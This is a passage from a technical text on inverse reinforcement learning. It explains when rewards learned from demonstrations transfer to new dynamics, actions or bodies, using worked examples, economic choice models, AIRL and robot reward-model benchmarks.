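The test covers only one planned target environment. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that exact transfer to any dynamics close to the source, under any limits on the agent's behaviour, requires knowing the reward up to a constant, however narrow the range of dynamics. Their proof uses two sets of dynamics within the range for which only constant shifts of the true reward give the right policy in both. Behaviour in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward, so a learner that places no restriction on the reward cannot meet this requirement when there are two or more states.

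They also show that limits on behaviour are another source of ambiguity. Their example has one state and two actions with rewards 0 and 2. A soft-optimal agent would choose the better action 88% of the time, but a safety rule caps this at 75%. An observer who ignores the rule infers a difference in reward of about 1.1 and predicts that the agent will still choose the better action 75% of the time once the rule is lifted. An observer who knows about the rule can infer only that the difference is at least about 1.1.

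If rewards can also depend on the next state, no change in the dynamics passes, because next-state redistribution can then give an action any average reward wherever its dynamics change, as the previous section explained. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the dynamics of every action change in every state, any policy could be optimal in the target environment, given what the observer knows. The last environment in the machine example is of this kind, so it passes only if the owner's reward does not depend on the next state.

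Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a grid that wraps around at its edges. In the source environment the ground is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right lands with equal probability on the square to the right or on one of the two squares diagonal to it. The other directions work the same way. In the target environment the agent always goes where it intends. One reward gives +1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. A second reward gives −1 for the square directly to the right and +2 for each of its two diagonal neighbours, with the signs reversed on the left. In the source, both rewards average +1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. In the target, the agent does best by going right under the first reward and left under the second.

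Their theorem covers strictly optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators, along with any other model in which redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged. It would also cover a more realistic model of human error if people's choices in that model still depended only on expected returns. The same ambiguity affects an observer who is slightly wrong about the source dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that such an observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1, even if the reward will be used in the source environment itself.

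Changing the discount factor is just as damaging, whether or not rewards depend on the next state. If only γ changes, some algebra shows that the matrices M_a match only when P_a = P_J for every action, which means that actions never affect the next state. Skalse and Abate found the same exception to their theorem on discount factors.

A new starting state is harmless if the observer knows the demonstrator's policy in every state that matters, because the starting state doesn't appear in the matrices. But if the target environment starts the agent among transitions the demonstrator could never reach, the data won't cover them, and the observer will need new evidence.

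### What remains when the premises are relaxed

These theorems cover every possible reward, but after a small change in the dynamics, the only rewards that lead to a wrong choice may be far-fetched ones, like the reward of 180 in the previous section. Suppose servicing now fails 2% of the time, so that k falls from 0.4 to 0.384. Servicing is then better by 1 − 0.016w, so skipping is the right choice only if a worn week costs more than 62.5, over six times the true figure. An observer who is confident that it costs between 0 and 20 can recommend servicing. If γ rises to 0.9 instead, servicing is better by 1 + 0.05w, so skipping is the right choice only if the owner values a worn week at more than +20, which is easy to rule out.

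Such bounds help much less when the dynamics change a lot. When servicing is half as effective, the right choice switches at w = 5, which is well inside the plausible range. The two rewards for the slippery grid are not extreme either.

Skalse and Abate describe a probabilistic version of this reasoning. Suppose the true reward belongs to a set of plausible rewards with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learning algorithm always returns a member of that set. Any guarantee that holds within the set then holds for the learned reward with at least that probability. They leave finding a suitable set and proving a guarantee for it to future work.

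The theorems also require exact agreement, which a user may not need. If servicing fails 2% of the time and w is between 0 and 20, the predicted share of weeks with a service is between 66% and 73%, which may be precise enough. In economics, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues take this approach in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They observe that the data determine only a narrow set of counterfactuals exactly, and study how much one can still learn about the rest. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also accept a small loss, which helps explain how they could later prove a guarantee for small changes in dynamics with a single demonstrator. They also limit the possible rewards to a bounded set.

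Ruling out rewards that depend on the next state removes the most sweeping result, but it is a factual assumption about the demonstrator that can easily be wrong. Suppose the owner's loss from wear is a repair bill of 8, due whenever an action leaves the machine worn. In the source, skipping then has an average reward of −4 and servicing has −3, in either state. Storing those averages gives, up to a constant, the reward with w = 0 and c = −1. That reward looked like an odd fondness for servicing, but an ordinary repair bill also produces it. When servicing becomes half as effective, its true average falls to −5 and skipping becomes better, but the stored averages still favour servicing.

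## Checking a change in the available actions

When an agent gains or loses actions, its other actions keep the same dynamics, so the failures described in the previous section do not necessarily occur. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that removing an action is safe, but adding one is safe only if the new action is a combination of existing ones.

In a dynamic discrete choice model, the agent's private reasons for liking each action are called shocks. The shocks do not affect the next state. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, the agent looks soft-optimal, and Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy bonus equals the average shock the agent receives from the actions it chooses.

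### Removing an action

Any reward that fits soft-optimal behaviour equals the true reward plus γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. Suppose the target environment lacks some of the actions but has the same discount factor and the same dynamics for the rest. The two rewards still differ by the same term for each remaining action. This term is potential shaping in the target environment, so both rewards have the same optimal policies there and the transfer loss is zero.

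The argument also works if only some states lose the action, if λ differs in the target, or if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. It works for rewards that depend on the next state too, because next-state redistribution cannot change an action's average reward while the action's dynamics stay the same.

In this version of the commute, the connection always holds, and at the junction the commuter can take a 20-minute train or a 40-minute bus. With λ = 5 and γ = 0.95, the commuter chooses the connecting route at home on 90% of days and then takes the train 98% of the time. If the railway withdraws the 20-minute train, the connecting route is worth −20 + 0.95 × −40 = −58, against −50 for the direct train, so a soft-optimal commuter chooses the connecting route on only 17% of days.

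A cloned policy with the missing train removed still takes the connecting route on 90% of days and then always catches the bus. The reward λ log π, which was no better than a cloned policy when the dynamics changed, does much better here. At home, it assigns −0.5 to the connecting route and −11.6 to the direct train. At the junction, it assigns −20.1 to the bus. With only the bus left at the junction, the connecting route is worth about −19.6. This is 8 less than the direct train, exactly as under the true reward, so the predicted share of days on the connecting route is again 17%. The commuter rarely took the bus, so λ log π gives it a low reward, which a planner can take into account when choosing a route at home.

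Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use λ log π in this way to predict how people would respond if a platform withdrew an option or a clinic offered fewer treatments. They prove that λ log π also gives the correct difference in value between any two policies under the source dynamics and discount factor. In the example, it gives the correct loss from withdrawing the train, about 11 discounted minutes per journey.

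Sometimes removing an action also removes states. If the railway closes the junction, the connecting route goes too. None of the remaining actions led to the junction, so its potential doesn't appear in their rewards. The removal is therefore safe. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove this for models in which part of the state records the agent's last action, as in many studies of firms.

Deleting a state becomes a problem when a remaining action used to lead there, because that action must now lead somewhere else. If someone closes X in the L/R example and L leads to Y instead, the shaped reward of 9 for L causes the same mistake as before. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider removals in which each deleted state has a fixed replacement, or a fixed lottery over replacements. Such a removal is safe only if, for each deleted state, an agent that repeated one remaining action forever would have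 reached that state with the same discounted probability whichever action it repeated.

### Removal after strictly optimal behaviour

Removing an action is not safe if the demonstrator was strictly optimal. Suppose the commuter has three ways to travel from home: the connecting train, worth −41.85, the direct train, worth −50, and a slow bus, worth −90. This commuter always takes the connecting train, so the observer learns that the other two are worse but not which of them is better. A reward that swaps their values fits the commuter's choices perfectly. If the railway then withdraws the connecting train, a planner with that reward takes the bus and loses 40 compared with the direct train.

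This can happen in every state at once. Skalse and Abate note that for any choice of one or more actions in each state, some reward makes exactly those actions optimal. We can use any such reward for the actions that will remain, and give the action that will be removed a higher reward than all of them, the same in every state. A strictly optimal demonstrator would then always take that action. If the observer saw only this, any behaviour could be optimal after the removal.

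Choice frequencies solve this problem because they also show how the demonstrator's rarely chosen actions compare with one another, but the observer needs enough data to estimate the frequencies. With λ = 5 and 250 journeys a year, the commuter takes the direct train about 41 times and the slow bus less than once in fifty years, so the direct train is clearly better. With λ = 1, a year's record would probably contain neither. The proof that removal is safe assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. Van der Laan and colleagues, who work with finite samples, assume that no action's probability falls below some positive minimum.

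### Adding an action

Let n be a new action in state s. Suppose there are weights w_a, adding up to 1, and a known number g such that

$$r(s,n) = \sum_a w_a\, r(s,a) + g, \qquad P(s' \mid s,n) = \sum_a w_a\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

Now replace the true reward with a shaped one and calculate the reward for n by the same rule. The result changes by

$$\sum_a w_a\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_a[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)\big) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_n[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

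where the subscript on each average shows which action's dynamics it uses. This is the shaping term that n should have, so the two rewards still have the same optimal policies. The weights can differ between states. They can even be negative, as long as the new action's probabilities are valid.

An express that reaches the office 5 minutes faster than the direct train satisfies the rule, with a weight of 1 on the direct train and g = 5. A ticket that puts the commuter on one of the two trains at random also satisfies it. The taxi from the first section goes to the office too, but g is unknown until we know how much the commuter dislikes paying the fare.

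Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove a converse for new actions whose rewards are a linear function of the existing rewards plus a known amount. The weights on the existing rewards must add up to 1, and the dynamics must match those weights. Surprisingly, knowing the new action's reward exactly is therefore not enough.

Suppose that in the L/R example a new action N ends the process at once, with a known reward of 0.5. R is still the best choice, with a reward of 1. A potential of 1 on S lowers the rewards of L and R to −1 and 0 without affecting the behaviour in the source. N's reward stays at 0.5, so a planner using the shaped reward chooses N and gets 0.5 less than it would from R. The demonstrations show only that R's reward is 1 higher than L's, not how either compares with N's reward, which comes from outside the data.

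Copying the reward of an action in another state t to an action in s fails for a similar reason. The copied reward has Φ(t) subtracted from it instead of Φ(s).

Predicting a person's behaviour also requires an assumption about the new action's shock. Suppose the railway adds a second direct train identical to the first. If each train has an independent shock, the soft-optimal model predicts that the connecting train's share will fall from 84% in the original commute to 72%, although a commuter who sees no difference between the direct trains would probably not change their habits. A planner that maximises reward doesn't have this problem, because a duplicate doesn't raise the best available value.

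### A firm that can enter or leave a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a simulated firm to show how much these conditions matter. Each period, the firm decides whether to be active in a market. The state records whether it was active last period and whether demand is high, medium or low. Entering costs 9, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 10 from selling equipment. A firm that stays active earns an operating profit that depends on demand, minus a fixed cost of 5.5. A firm that stays out earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.95 and the shocks are Gumbel with λ = 1.

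The researcher knows the firm's policy, the dynamics and the operating profits, but not the scrap value, entry cost or fixed cost. There are six states, each with one free potential. The three potentials for inactive firms must be zero because a firm that stays out always earns zero. The three for firms that were active last period must be equal because the scrap value doesn't depend on demand. Their shared value, φ, is the only number left free. Every model that fits has a scrap value of 10 − φ, an entry cost of 9 − 0.95φ and a fixed cost of 5.5 + 0.05φ.

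Data on scrap values and costs are rare, so researchers usually set one of them to zero. The table compares the true model with the two shortcuts, which fit the firm's behaviour equally well.

| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 (φ = 10) | Fixed cost set to 0 (φ = −110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entering at low demand | 72.99% | 72.99% | 72.99% |
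| The same, with entry cost cut by 0.9 | 80.33% | 80.33% | 80.33% |
| The same, with entry cost cut by 10% | 80.33% | 72.53% | 99.81% |
| Chance of staying active at medium demand | 80.91% | 80.91% | 80.91% |
| The same, with entry cost cut by 10% | 69.59% | 81.44% | 0.44% |

A subsidy in effect replaces the action of entering with a new action that has the same dynamics. If the government pays the firm 0.9, the new action has a weight of 1 on the old one and g = 0.9, so the rule for adding actions guarantees that all three models agree. If the government instead pays 10% of the entry cost, the weight is 0.9 and the rule no longer guarantees agreement, even though the two subsidies are worth the same in the true model.

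The models' predictions differ because the subsidy, which is 10% of the fitted entry cost, equals 0.9 − 0.095φ. When the scrap value is set to zero, the subsidy is −0.05, which makes it a small tax and lowers the predicted chance of entry. When the fixed cost is set to zero, the subsidy is 11.35, and the firm does best by repeatedly leaving and re-entering the market. The subsidy actually raises the value of an inactive firm facing low demand by 5.5, but the first model predicts a loss of 0.3 and the second a gain of 90.

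The same distinction applies to Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company should replace an engine. A researcher can safely predict the effect of raising the replacement cost by a stated sum, but predicting the effect of a 10% increase requires further assumptions. Rust assumed that the replacement cost is the same at every mileage and that the running cost of a new engine is zero.

Changing the dynamics of demand is safe in the firm model. The only remaining potential depends on whether the firm was active, so the demand probabilities do not enter the shaping terms. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues make all three levels of demand equally likely each period, all three models predict an 86.97% chance of entry. This result assumes that the scrap value is the same at every level of demand.

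They also replace the firm's entry cost with one estimated in another market, where the true entry cost is 6. Setting the scrap value to zero in both markets doesn't make the estimates comparable, because the true scrap value is 10 in the first and 8 in the second. The borrowed estimate then has the same effect as a true entry cost of 7.9. If the researcher sets both fixed costs to zero instead, the borrowed estimate acts as a bonus of 41.5 for entering. The true chance of entry at low demand is 91%, but the two fitted models predict 82% and 100%, respectively. Combining parts of rewards learned from different agents is therefore risky, even if the researcher used the same convention for both.

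### Farmland in the United States

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar split in real data. They modelled landowners' yearly decisions about whether to plant crops on a field, using data from several hundred US counties, mostly between 2010 and 2013. The state includes how long ago the field last grew crops. The reward combines measured returns with the costs of switching between land uses, and behaviour alone doesn't determine those costs.

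One estimate of the model sets all the switching costs of not planting to zero, as an earlier study had done. The other uses the resale price of land to measure the owner's value function V. Knowing V removes the ambiguity, because V was the only unknown in the formula for the reward.

If the costs of not planting are set to zero, planting appears to cost $722 an acre on a field that grew crops last year and $2,584 after a year without crops. With the resale prices, the estimates are $1,229 and $1,119, so a year's rest makes planting slightly cheaper. The second result is more plausible because rest lets the soil recover, and a statistical test rejected the assumption that the costs of not planting are zero. But the confidence intervals around the planting costs are wide, and the method relies on sale prices matching what the land is worth to its owner.

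Both versions predict the same response to a lasting rise in crop returns. The long-run elasticity is 0.57, so a 10% rise in returns increases cropland by about 5.7%. Returns are measured, and their variation shows how strongly owners respond to them, so the rise adds a known quantity to the reward.

The versions predict opposite effects for a tax on fertiliser, which the researchers represented as an extra cost of replanting equal to 10% of the benefit of resting a field for a year. In the long run, cropland falls by 16% in the version with the resale prices but rises by 32% in the version with the costs of not planting set to zero, where the estimated benefit of rest is negative and the tax becomes a subsidy. The size of this tax depends on the difference between planting costs in two states, and potential shaping can change that difference without affecting behaviour.

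### Agents that gain new actions

A robot may get a new gripper, or a software agent may get a new tool. If the tool only carries out several old actions in sequence, and takes as long as they did, the learned reward still works, because the potentials of the states in between cancel when the discounted rewards of the steps are added up. If the tool does the same work in a single step, the final state's potential is discounted only once, and the terms no longer cancel.

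Most new actions are useful because they do something that no mixture of the old ones could. The demonstrations then put no limit on how wrong the learned reward for the new action can be. That reward comes from the learning algorithm or from an assumption about the reward's form, such as the assumption, examined in the next section, that rewards don't depend on actions. If the learned reward is too low, the agent loses at most what the new action would have gained. If it is too high, the agent takes the action, and the loss is limited only by how bad the action is. A similar problem arises when a stronger language model produces outputs unlike any that people judged, as a later section explains.

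Asking someone to compare the new action with an old one helps most when both lead to the same next states, because the answer then supplies the missing g. If they lead to different states, even an exact comparison of the immediate rewards is not enough, because the potentials of those states still differ. The user then needs to see what the demonstrator does when the new action is available, or make assumptions about the reward. In the meantime, the user can forbid the new action, which limits the agent to the actions the demonstrations cover but gives up any gain from the new one.

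## Restricting the form of the reward

Assuming something about the form of the true reward lets an observer with data from only one environment rule out many rewards that the data alone cannot distinguish. This is the easiest remedy because it needs no further observations. The most common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state.

In the L/R example, an agent that earns 1 for choosing R behaves the same as one that earns about 1.11 for being at Y, because 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1. If the reward can depend only on the state, only the second explanation is possible. This restriction also excludes the shaped reward that caused the earlier problem, because it rewarded L and R differently in the same state.

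### When one environment is enough

Any reward that explains soft-optimal behaviour differs from the true one by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). If both rewards depend only on the state, this difference must be the same for every action, so all the actions in a state must lead to the same average potential. With J as the reference action again,

$$(P_a - P_J)\,\Phi = 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

A constant Φ always satisfies this equation. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in one environment identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if no other Φ satisfies it. To check this condition, one can stack the matrices P_a − P_J vertically. Rolland and colleagues note that with n states, the stacked matrix must have rank n − 1.

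When the dynamics are deterministic, two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Φ must have the same value at linked states, so one environment is enough exactly when all states are linked to each other. Cao and colleagues show that the same rule works for random dynamics if the actions in each state give as many linearly independent distributions over next states as there are possible next states.

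In the L/R example, X and Y are linked because S leads to both, so a potential of 10 on X alone is impossible. But S is not linked to either. Adding c to the rewards at X and Y and subtracting 0.9c from the reward at S leaves behaviour unchanged. This change is harmless if L is redirected to Y, but it matters if the agent gains an action that ends the process at S, because the agent would then receive the −0.9c without the later c that cancels it.

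### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the state-only assumption into a practical algorithm, known as AIRL. It trains two models against each other. A learner tries to behave like the demonstrator, and a discriminator tries to tell their behaviour apart. The discriminator estimates the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator as

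$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{1 + \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(-f(s,a,s')\big)}$$

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a function that the discriminator learns. The learner receives log D − log(1 − D) as its reward, which simplifies to f − log π. Since −log π averages to the entropy of the policy, the learner is maximising f plus an entropy bonus with λ = 1. The two models take turns to improve until the learner matches the demonstrator and the discriminator can only guess. D is then ½ everywhere, so f must equal log π.

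This would be useless for transfer, because log π is the cloned policy written as a reward. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The term g is the reward to be transferred, and h absorbs the shaping. To see why this works, suppose that the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state. Then log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

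$$\gamma\big(h(s') - V(s')\big) = r(s) - V(s) - g(s) + h(s)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on s′, so h − V must have the same value at every state that s leads to. If all states are linked, h − V is the same everywhere, and g equals r plus a constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if g = r + C, then h = V + C/(1 − γ).

The proof requires that the true reward and g both depend only on the state, that the dynamics are deterministic, that all states are linked, and that training reaches the exact optimum with data that cover the relevant transitions. Rawat and Rust point out that the split is only approximate when the dynamics are random, because f would have to equal log π(a|s) whichever next state occurred. h would then have to be equal across all the outcomes of an action, even though some outcomes are better than others. Cao and colleagues' condition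 can still hold in such an environment, so the behaviour may identify the reward even though AIRL recovers it only roughly. AIRL also has to act in the source environment during training, so it can't learn from recordings alone.

### The maze, the ant and later tests

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward and gave optimal behaviour under new dynamics. A version in which g could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

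They then ran two harder transfer tests. In the first, a point had to go left around a wall to reach a goal in a maze, but right around it in the target environment. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The table gives mean scores in the target environments over five runs. It includes two earlier adversarial methods: GAIL, which copies a policy, and GAN-GCL, whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories.

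| What was transferred | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The ant learned to crawl on its two remaining legs, which no other method achieved, but it scored only 41% of the score it got with the true reward. GAN-GCL failed even with a state-only reward because it had not learned the original task well, so the restriction does not help if training goes wrong. The restriction can also hurt performance without transfer. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one.

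Several later papers reported that AIRL transferred poorly, and researchers disagree about why. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, attribute this to forgetting as well as shaping. By the end of training, the discriminator has long been trained on a learner nearly as good as the demonstrator, and may no longer score bad behaviour correctly. A new agent in the target environment starts out behaving badly, so it gets misleading rewards when it needs guidance. Fu and colleagues had noticed this problem and trained the discriminator on behaviour from the last 20 rounds. Luo and colleagues instead average over discriminators saved throughout training.

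They also drop the state-only assumption. Their discriminator takes as input a compressed version of the state and action, trained to contain as little information as possible about the next state. On four simulated control tasks with changed dynamics, this method obtained more true reward than the adversarial methods they compared it with. However, it makes a different assumption about the reward. If the demonstrator cares about the same features of an action that determine the next state, the compression may remove information needed to represent the reward.

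Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that AIRL's rewards fail to transfer because of the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside it. They average the dynamics over the demonstrator's actions into a single matrix P, and claim that one environment is enough to learn a transferable reward exactly when P − I has rank n − 1. They then use random matrix theory to show that large random environments almost always meet this condition.

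This test is too easy to pass, because an environment passes whenever the demonstrator can eventually get from every state to every other. Suppose servicing the machine from the earlier example had no effect, so that it was worn next week with probability 0.5 whatever the owner did. P − I would still have rank 1, as the test requires for two states, but we could learn nothing from the owner's choices about how bad wear is. Cao and colleagues' condition correctly fails here, since P_a − P_J is zero. Zhang and colleagues' practical advice may still be good, since they got much better transfer when the algorithm used in the source environment learned only from its current policy's experience and the one used in the target reused old experience.

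AIRL looks weaker in some recent comparisons. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*, a list of published benchmark results, gives normalised transfer scores of 6 for AIRL and 96 for TRIRL, a method from May 2026. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) tested rewards for Arctic shipping routes by training new agents on them and sending these agents to destinations held out of the training data. Agents trained on rewards from a form of AIRL that learns a single reward arrived in 59% of episodes, about the same as with GAIL's discriminator and well above the 9% for random steering. The canonical form of AIRL, which has a separate state-only g, transferred best, scoring 0.81. The study concludes that the form of the reward and the stability of training matter more than modelling the demonstrators' hidden circumstances.

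*ConTraIRL* (2026) tries to learn the restriction from data. It uses demonstrations from several combinations of goals and dynamics, and looks for features that reflect the goal but not the dynamics. It then tests whether the resulting reward works for combinations absent from the demonstrations.

### Rewards built from known features

The observer can let the reward depend on the action but assume that it is a weighted sum of a few known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. Economists often restrict payoffs in a similar way, as Rust did in the bus-engine study.

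Using few features is not always enough to determine the reward. Features help only if no weighted sum of them, apart from a constant, looks like potential shaping. The machine owner's reward has only two features, wear and servicing, but the owner's behaviour shows only that 0.4w − c = 1. If the observer also knows from an invoice that a service costs c = 3, then w must be 10.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact test of whether observed behaviour determines the reward weights when two demonstrators share a reward but face different dynamics or discount factors. With n states and d features, the unknowns are the n state values in each environment and the d feature weights, 2n + d in total. Every state and action supplies equations linking these unknowns to the observed behaviour. If the matrix of these equations has rank 2n + d, only one set of weights fits.

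They apply the test to a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states and 3 features. The rank is 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the two firms' behaviour determines the reward exactly. Without features, their behaviour could at best determine the reward up to a constant, as the next section explains. Here it also determines the constant, because no weighted sum of the three features gives the same nonzero number everywhere.

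This result needs the right features and accurate dynamics. If the firm also cares about something the features leave out, the weights will be wrong, although with so many equations, probably no weights will fit well. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated dynamics can change the rank, so a matrix computed from estimates may pass the test when the true matrix would fail it.

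### Rewards shared across robot bodies

Moving a task from a human hand to a robot gripper changes both the actions and the dynamics. A state-only reward can still apply to the new actions because the value of each depends only on the states it leads to. The observer can also learn the reward from ordinary video because it doesn't need to know what actions the demonstrator took.

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learned such a reward from videos of different bodies doing the same task. It trained a neural network to represent each video frame as a point, so that frames from the same stage of the task end up close together. The training takes a frame from one video, finds its closest match in a second video, and then finds the closest match to that in the first. It penalises the network if this last match isn't the original frame. The reward is the squared distance between the current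 frame's point and the average point for the videos' final frames, multiplied by a negative constant.

Zakka and colleagues tested this reward on a simulated task in which an agent sweeps three objects into a zone. The agent had one of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper with two arms. The long stick can push all three objects at once, while the gripper often moves them one at a time and takes more than twice as long. For each body in turn, they learned the reward from the other three and used it to train an agent with the body left out. Agents learned the task with the new bodies, and did so faster than with the other learned rewards. A reward learned from videos of people also worked for a simulated robot arm, but they did not train a physical robot.

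Rewards like this measure progress, so they are more like the value function V than the reward r. How close a state is to completion depends on what the body can do. The long stick can sweep three scattered objects to the goal in one motion, while the gripper needs several trips. So a reward that depends only on the state can still carry over some of the old bodies' dynamics. Learning from several different bodies should reduce this effect.

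By 2026, researchers were training general-purpose rewards of this kind on far more data. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 vision-language models as reward functions for many robots and tasks. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on over a million recordings from 21 robot bodies to predict how far a task has progressed and which of two recordings shows the better attempt. They tested it on recordings from six bodies, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from the training data.

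On successful test recordings, the predicted progress had a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time. The model scored 0.64, on a scale from −1 to 1, for ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts correctly, against 0.50 for the best earlier model. The ranking score is more informative than the correlation, because a version trained only to predict progress had almost the same correlation, 0.93, but scored just 0.31 for ranking. A reward can therefore track successful attempts closely but fail to detect bad ones, which an agent will often produce while it is still learning.

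Liang and colleagues also used the reward to train a physical arm that was not in the reward's training data. On two tasks, the arm's success rate was on average 2.4 times that achieved with the best alternative. The arm learned from expert and poor demonstrations recorded on the arm itself, so the experiment tests whether the reward can distinguish good behaviour from bad on a new arm, but not whether the arm could find good behaviour without demonstrations.

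The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that claims of transfer without new data depend on what was held out of training. One well-known video model works in new rooms, but only on a type of robot it was trained on. The survey also notes that motions that look alike can have different physical effects on different bodies. A rigid gripper might crack a cup that a soft hand would lift safely, and a reward based on video may miss the difference.

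### When the demonstrator cares about the action itself

People often care about what they do as well as what results from it. They dislike effort, and many would rather not lie even if lying worked. Rawat and Rust note that payoffs in economic models usually depend on actions, so AIRL's premises rarely hold there. Fitting a state-only reward in such cases attributes a person's feelings about an action to the states that the action leads to.

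If an observer of the machine's owner assumes that servicing costs nothing, the equation 0.4w − c = 1 gives w = 2.5 instead of the true 10. This reward fits the owner's behaviour perfectly, and the rank condition for state-only rewards holds. But because servicing is free under this reward, it is optimal whenever it reduces wear at all. If servicing becomes half as effective, the reward predicts that the owner will service the machine in 62% of weeks, but the true figure is 27%. A planner who maximises this reward services the machine every week and incurs a transfer loss of 5, the same as under the reward with w = 0.

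Sometimes the source data reveal the mistake. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain soft-optimal behaviour only if some list of values v satisfies

$$\lambda\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(J \mid s)\big) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,J)\big)\, v(s')$$

for every state and action. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so a wrong assumption often leaves them without a solution. The original machine passes only because servicing has the same effect in both states. Suppose instead that skipping leaves a sound machine worn with probability 0.5 and a worn machine worn with probability 0.9. The owner now services a sound machine 75% of the time and a worn one 99% of the time. A state-only reward that matches the first figure predicts 88% for the second, so no state-only reward fits both. If the misfit is small, Cao and colleagues suggest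 choosing the values that come closest to solving the equations, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions low.

An implausible reward is another warning sign. For example, a shop assistant might sell to 60% of customers who hear an honest description of a product and 80% of those who hear an exaggerated one. With λ = 1 and no discounting, an assistant who values a sale at 5 and assigns a penalty of 3.2 to exaggerating is honest with 90% of customers. An observer who assumes that only the outcome matters can explain this preference for the less effective method only by inferring that a sale is worth −11 to the assistant. If customers become suspicious and exaggeration sells to only 40%, the observer will predict that the assistant exaggerates to 90% of customers to avoid selling, when the assistant will actually be honest with 99%.

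The observer could try to fix the model by recording in the state whether the assistant exaggerated. The reward can then depend on honesty and still be state-only, but many rewards again fit the original behaviour. If a sale adds b to the reward and exaggerating subtracts c, every pair with c − 0.2b = 2.2 fits. Also watching the assistant with the suspicious customers would give a second equation, c + 0.2b = 4.2, and solving the two gives b = 5 and c = 3.2.

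## Observing behaviour in several environments

Observing the shop assistant with a second group of customers showed what the assistant wanted, because honesty had different consequences with those customers while the assistant's reward stayed the same. Observing behaviour in several environments can identify a reward even when the reward depends on the action. Behaviour in any one environment can't rule out certain changes to the reward, but combining environments leaves only the changes that none of them can rule out.

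In the machine owner example, every reward with 0.4w − c = 1, where w is the loss from a worn week and c is the loss from a service, explains the owner's behaviour in the source environment. Suppose the observer also watches the owner in an environment where servicing is half as effective, and the owner services the machine in 27% of weeks. Servicing must then be worse than skipping by 1, so 0.2w − c = −1. The only solution to both equations is the true one, w = 10 and c = 3.

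### The rank condition

Take two environments with the same n states and the same actions. Write P¹ₐ and P²ₐ for their transition matrices, γ₁ and γ₂ for their discount factors, π₁ and π₂ for the observed policies, and v₁ and v₂ for the demonstrator's unknown value functions. The formula for rewards that explain soft-optimal behaviour now gives the same reward in two ways:

$$r(\cdot,a) = \lambda\log\pi_1(a\mid\cdot) + (I-\gamma_1P^1_a)\,v_1 = \lambda\log\pi_2(a\mid\cdot) + (I-\gamma_2P^2_a)\,v_2$$

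Rearranging puts everything the observer knows on the right:

$$(I-\gamma_1P^1_a)\,v_1 - (I-\gamma_2P^2_a)\,v_2 = \lambda\log\pi_2(a\mid\cdot) - \lambda\log\pi_1(a\mid\cdot)$$

With k actions, this is a system of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Once the observer has solved it for v₁, the first formula gives the reward.

One freedom always remains. Adding 1/(1 − γ₁) to every entry of v₁ and 1/(1 − γ₂) to every entry of v₂ doesn't affect the left-hand side, because the probabilities in each row of a transition matrix add up to 1. This corresponds to adding 1 to the reward everywhere. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if there is no other freedom, which means that

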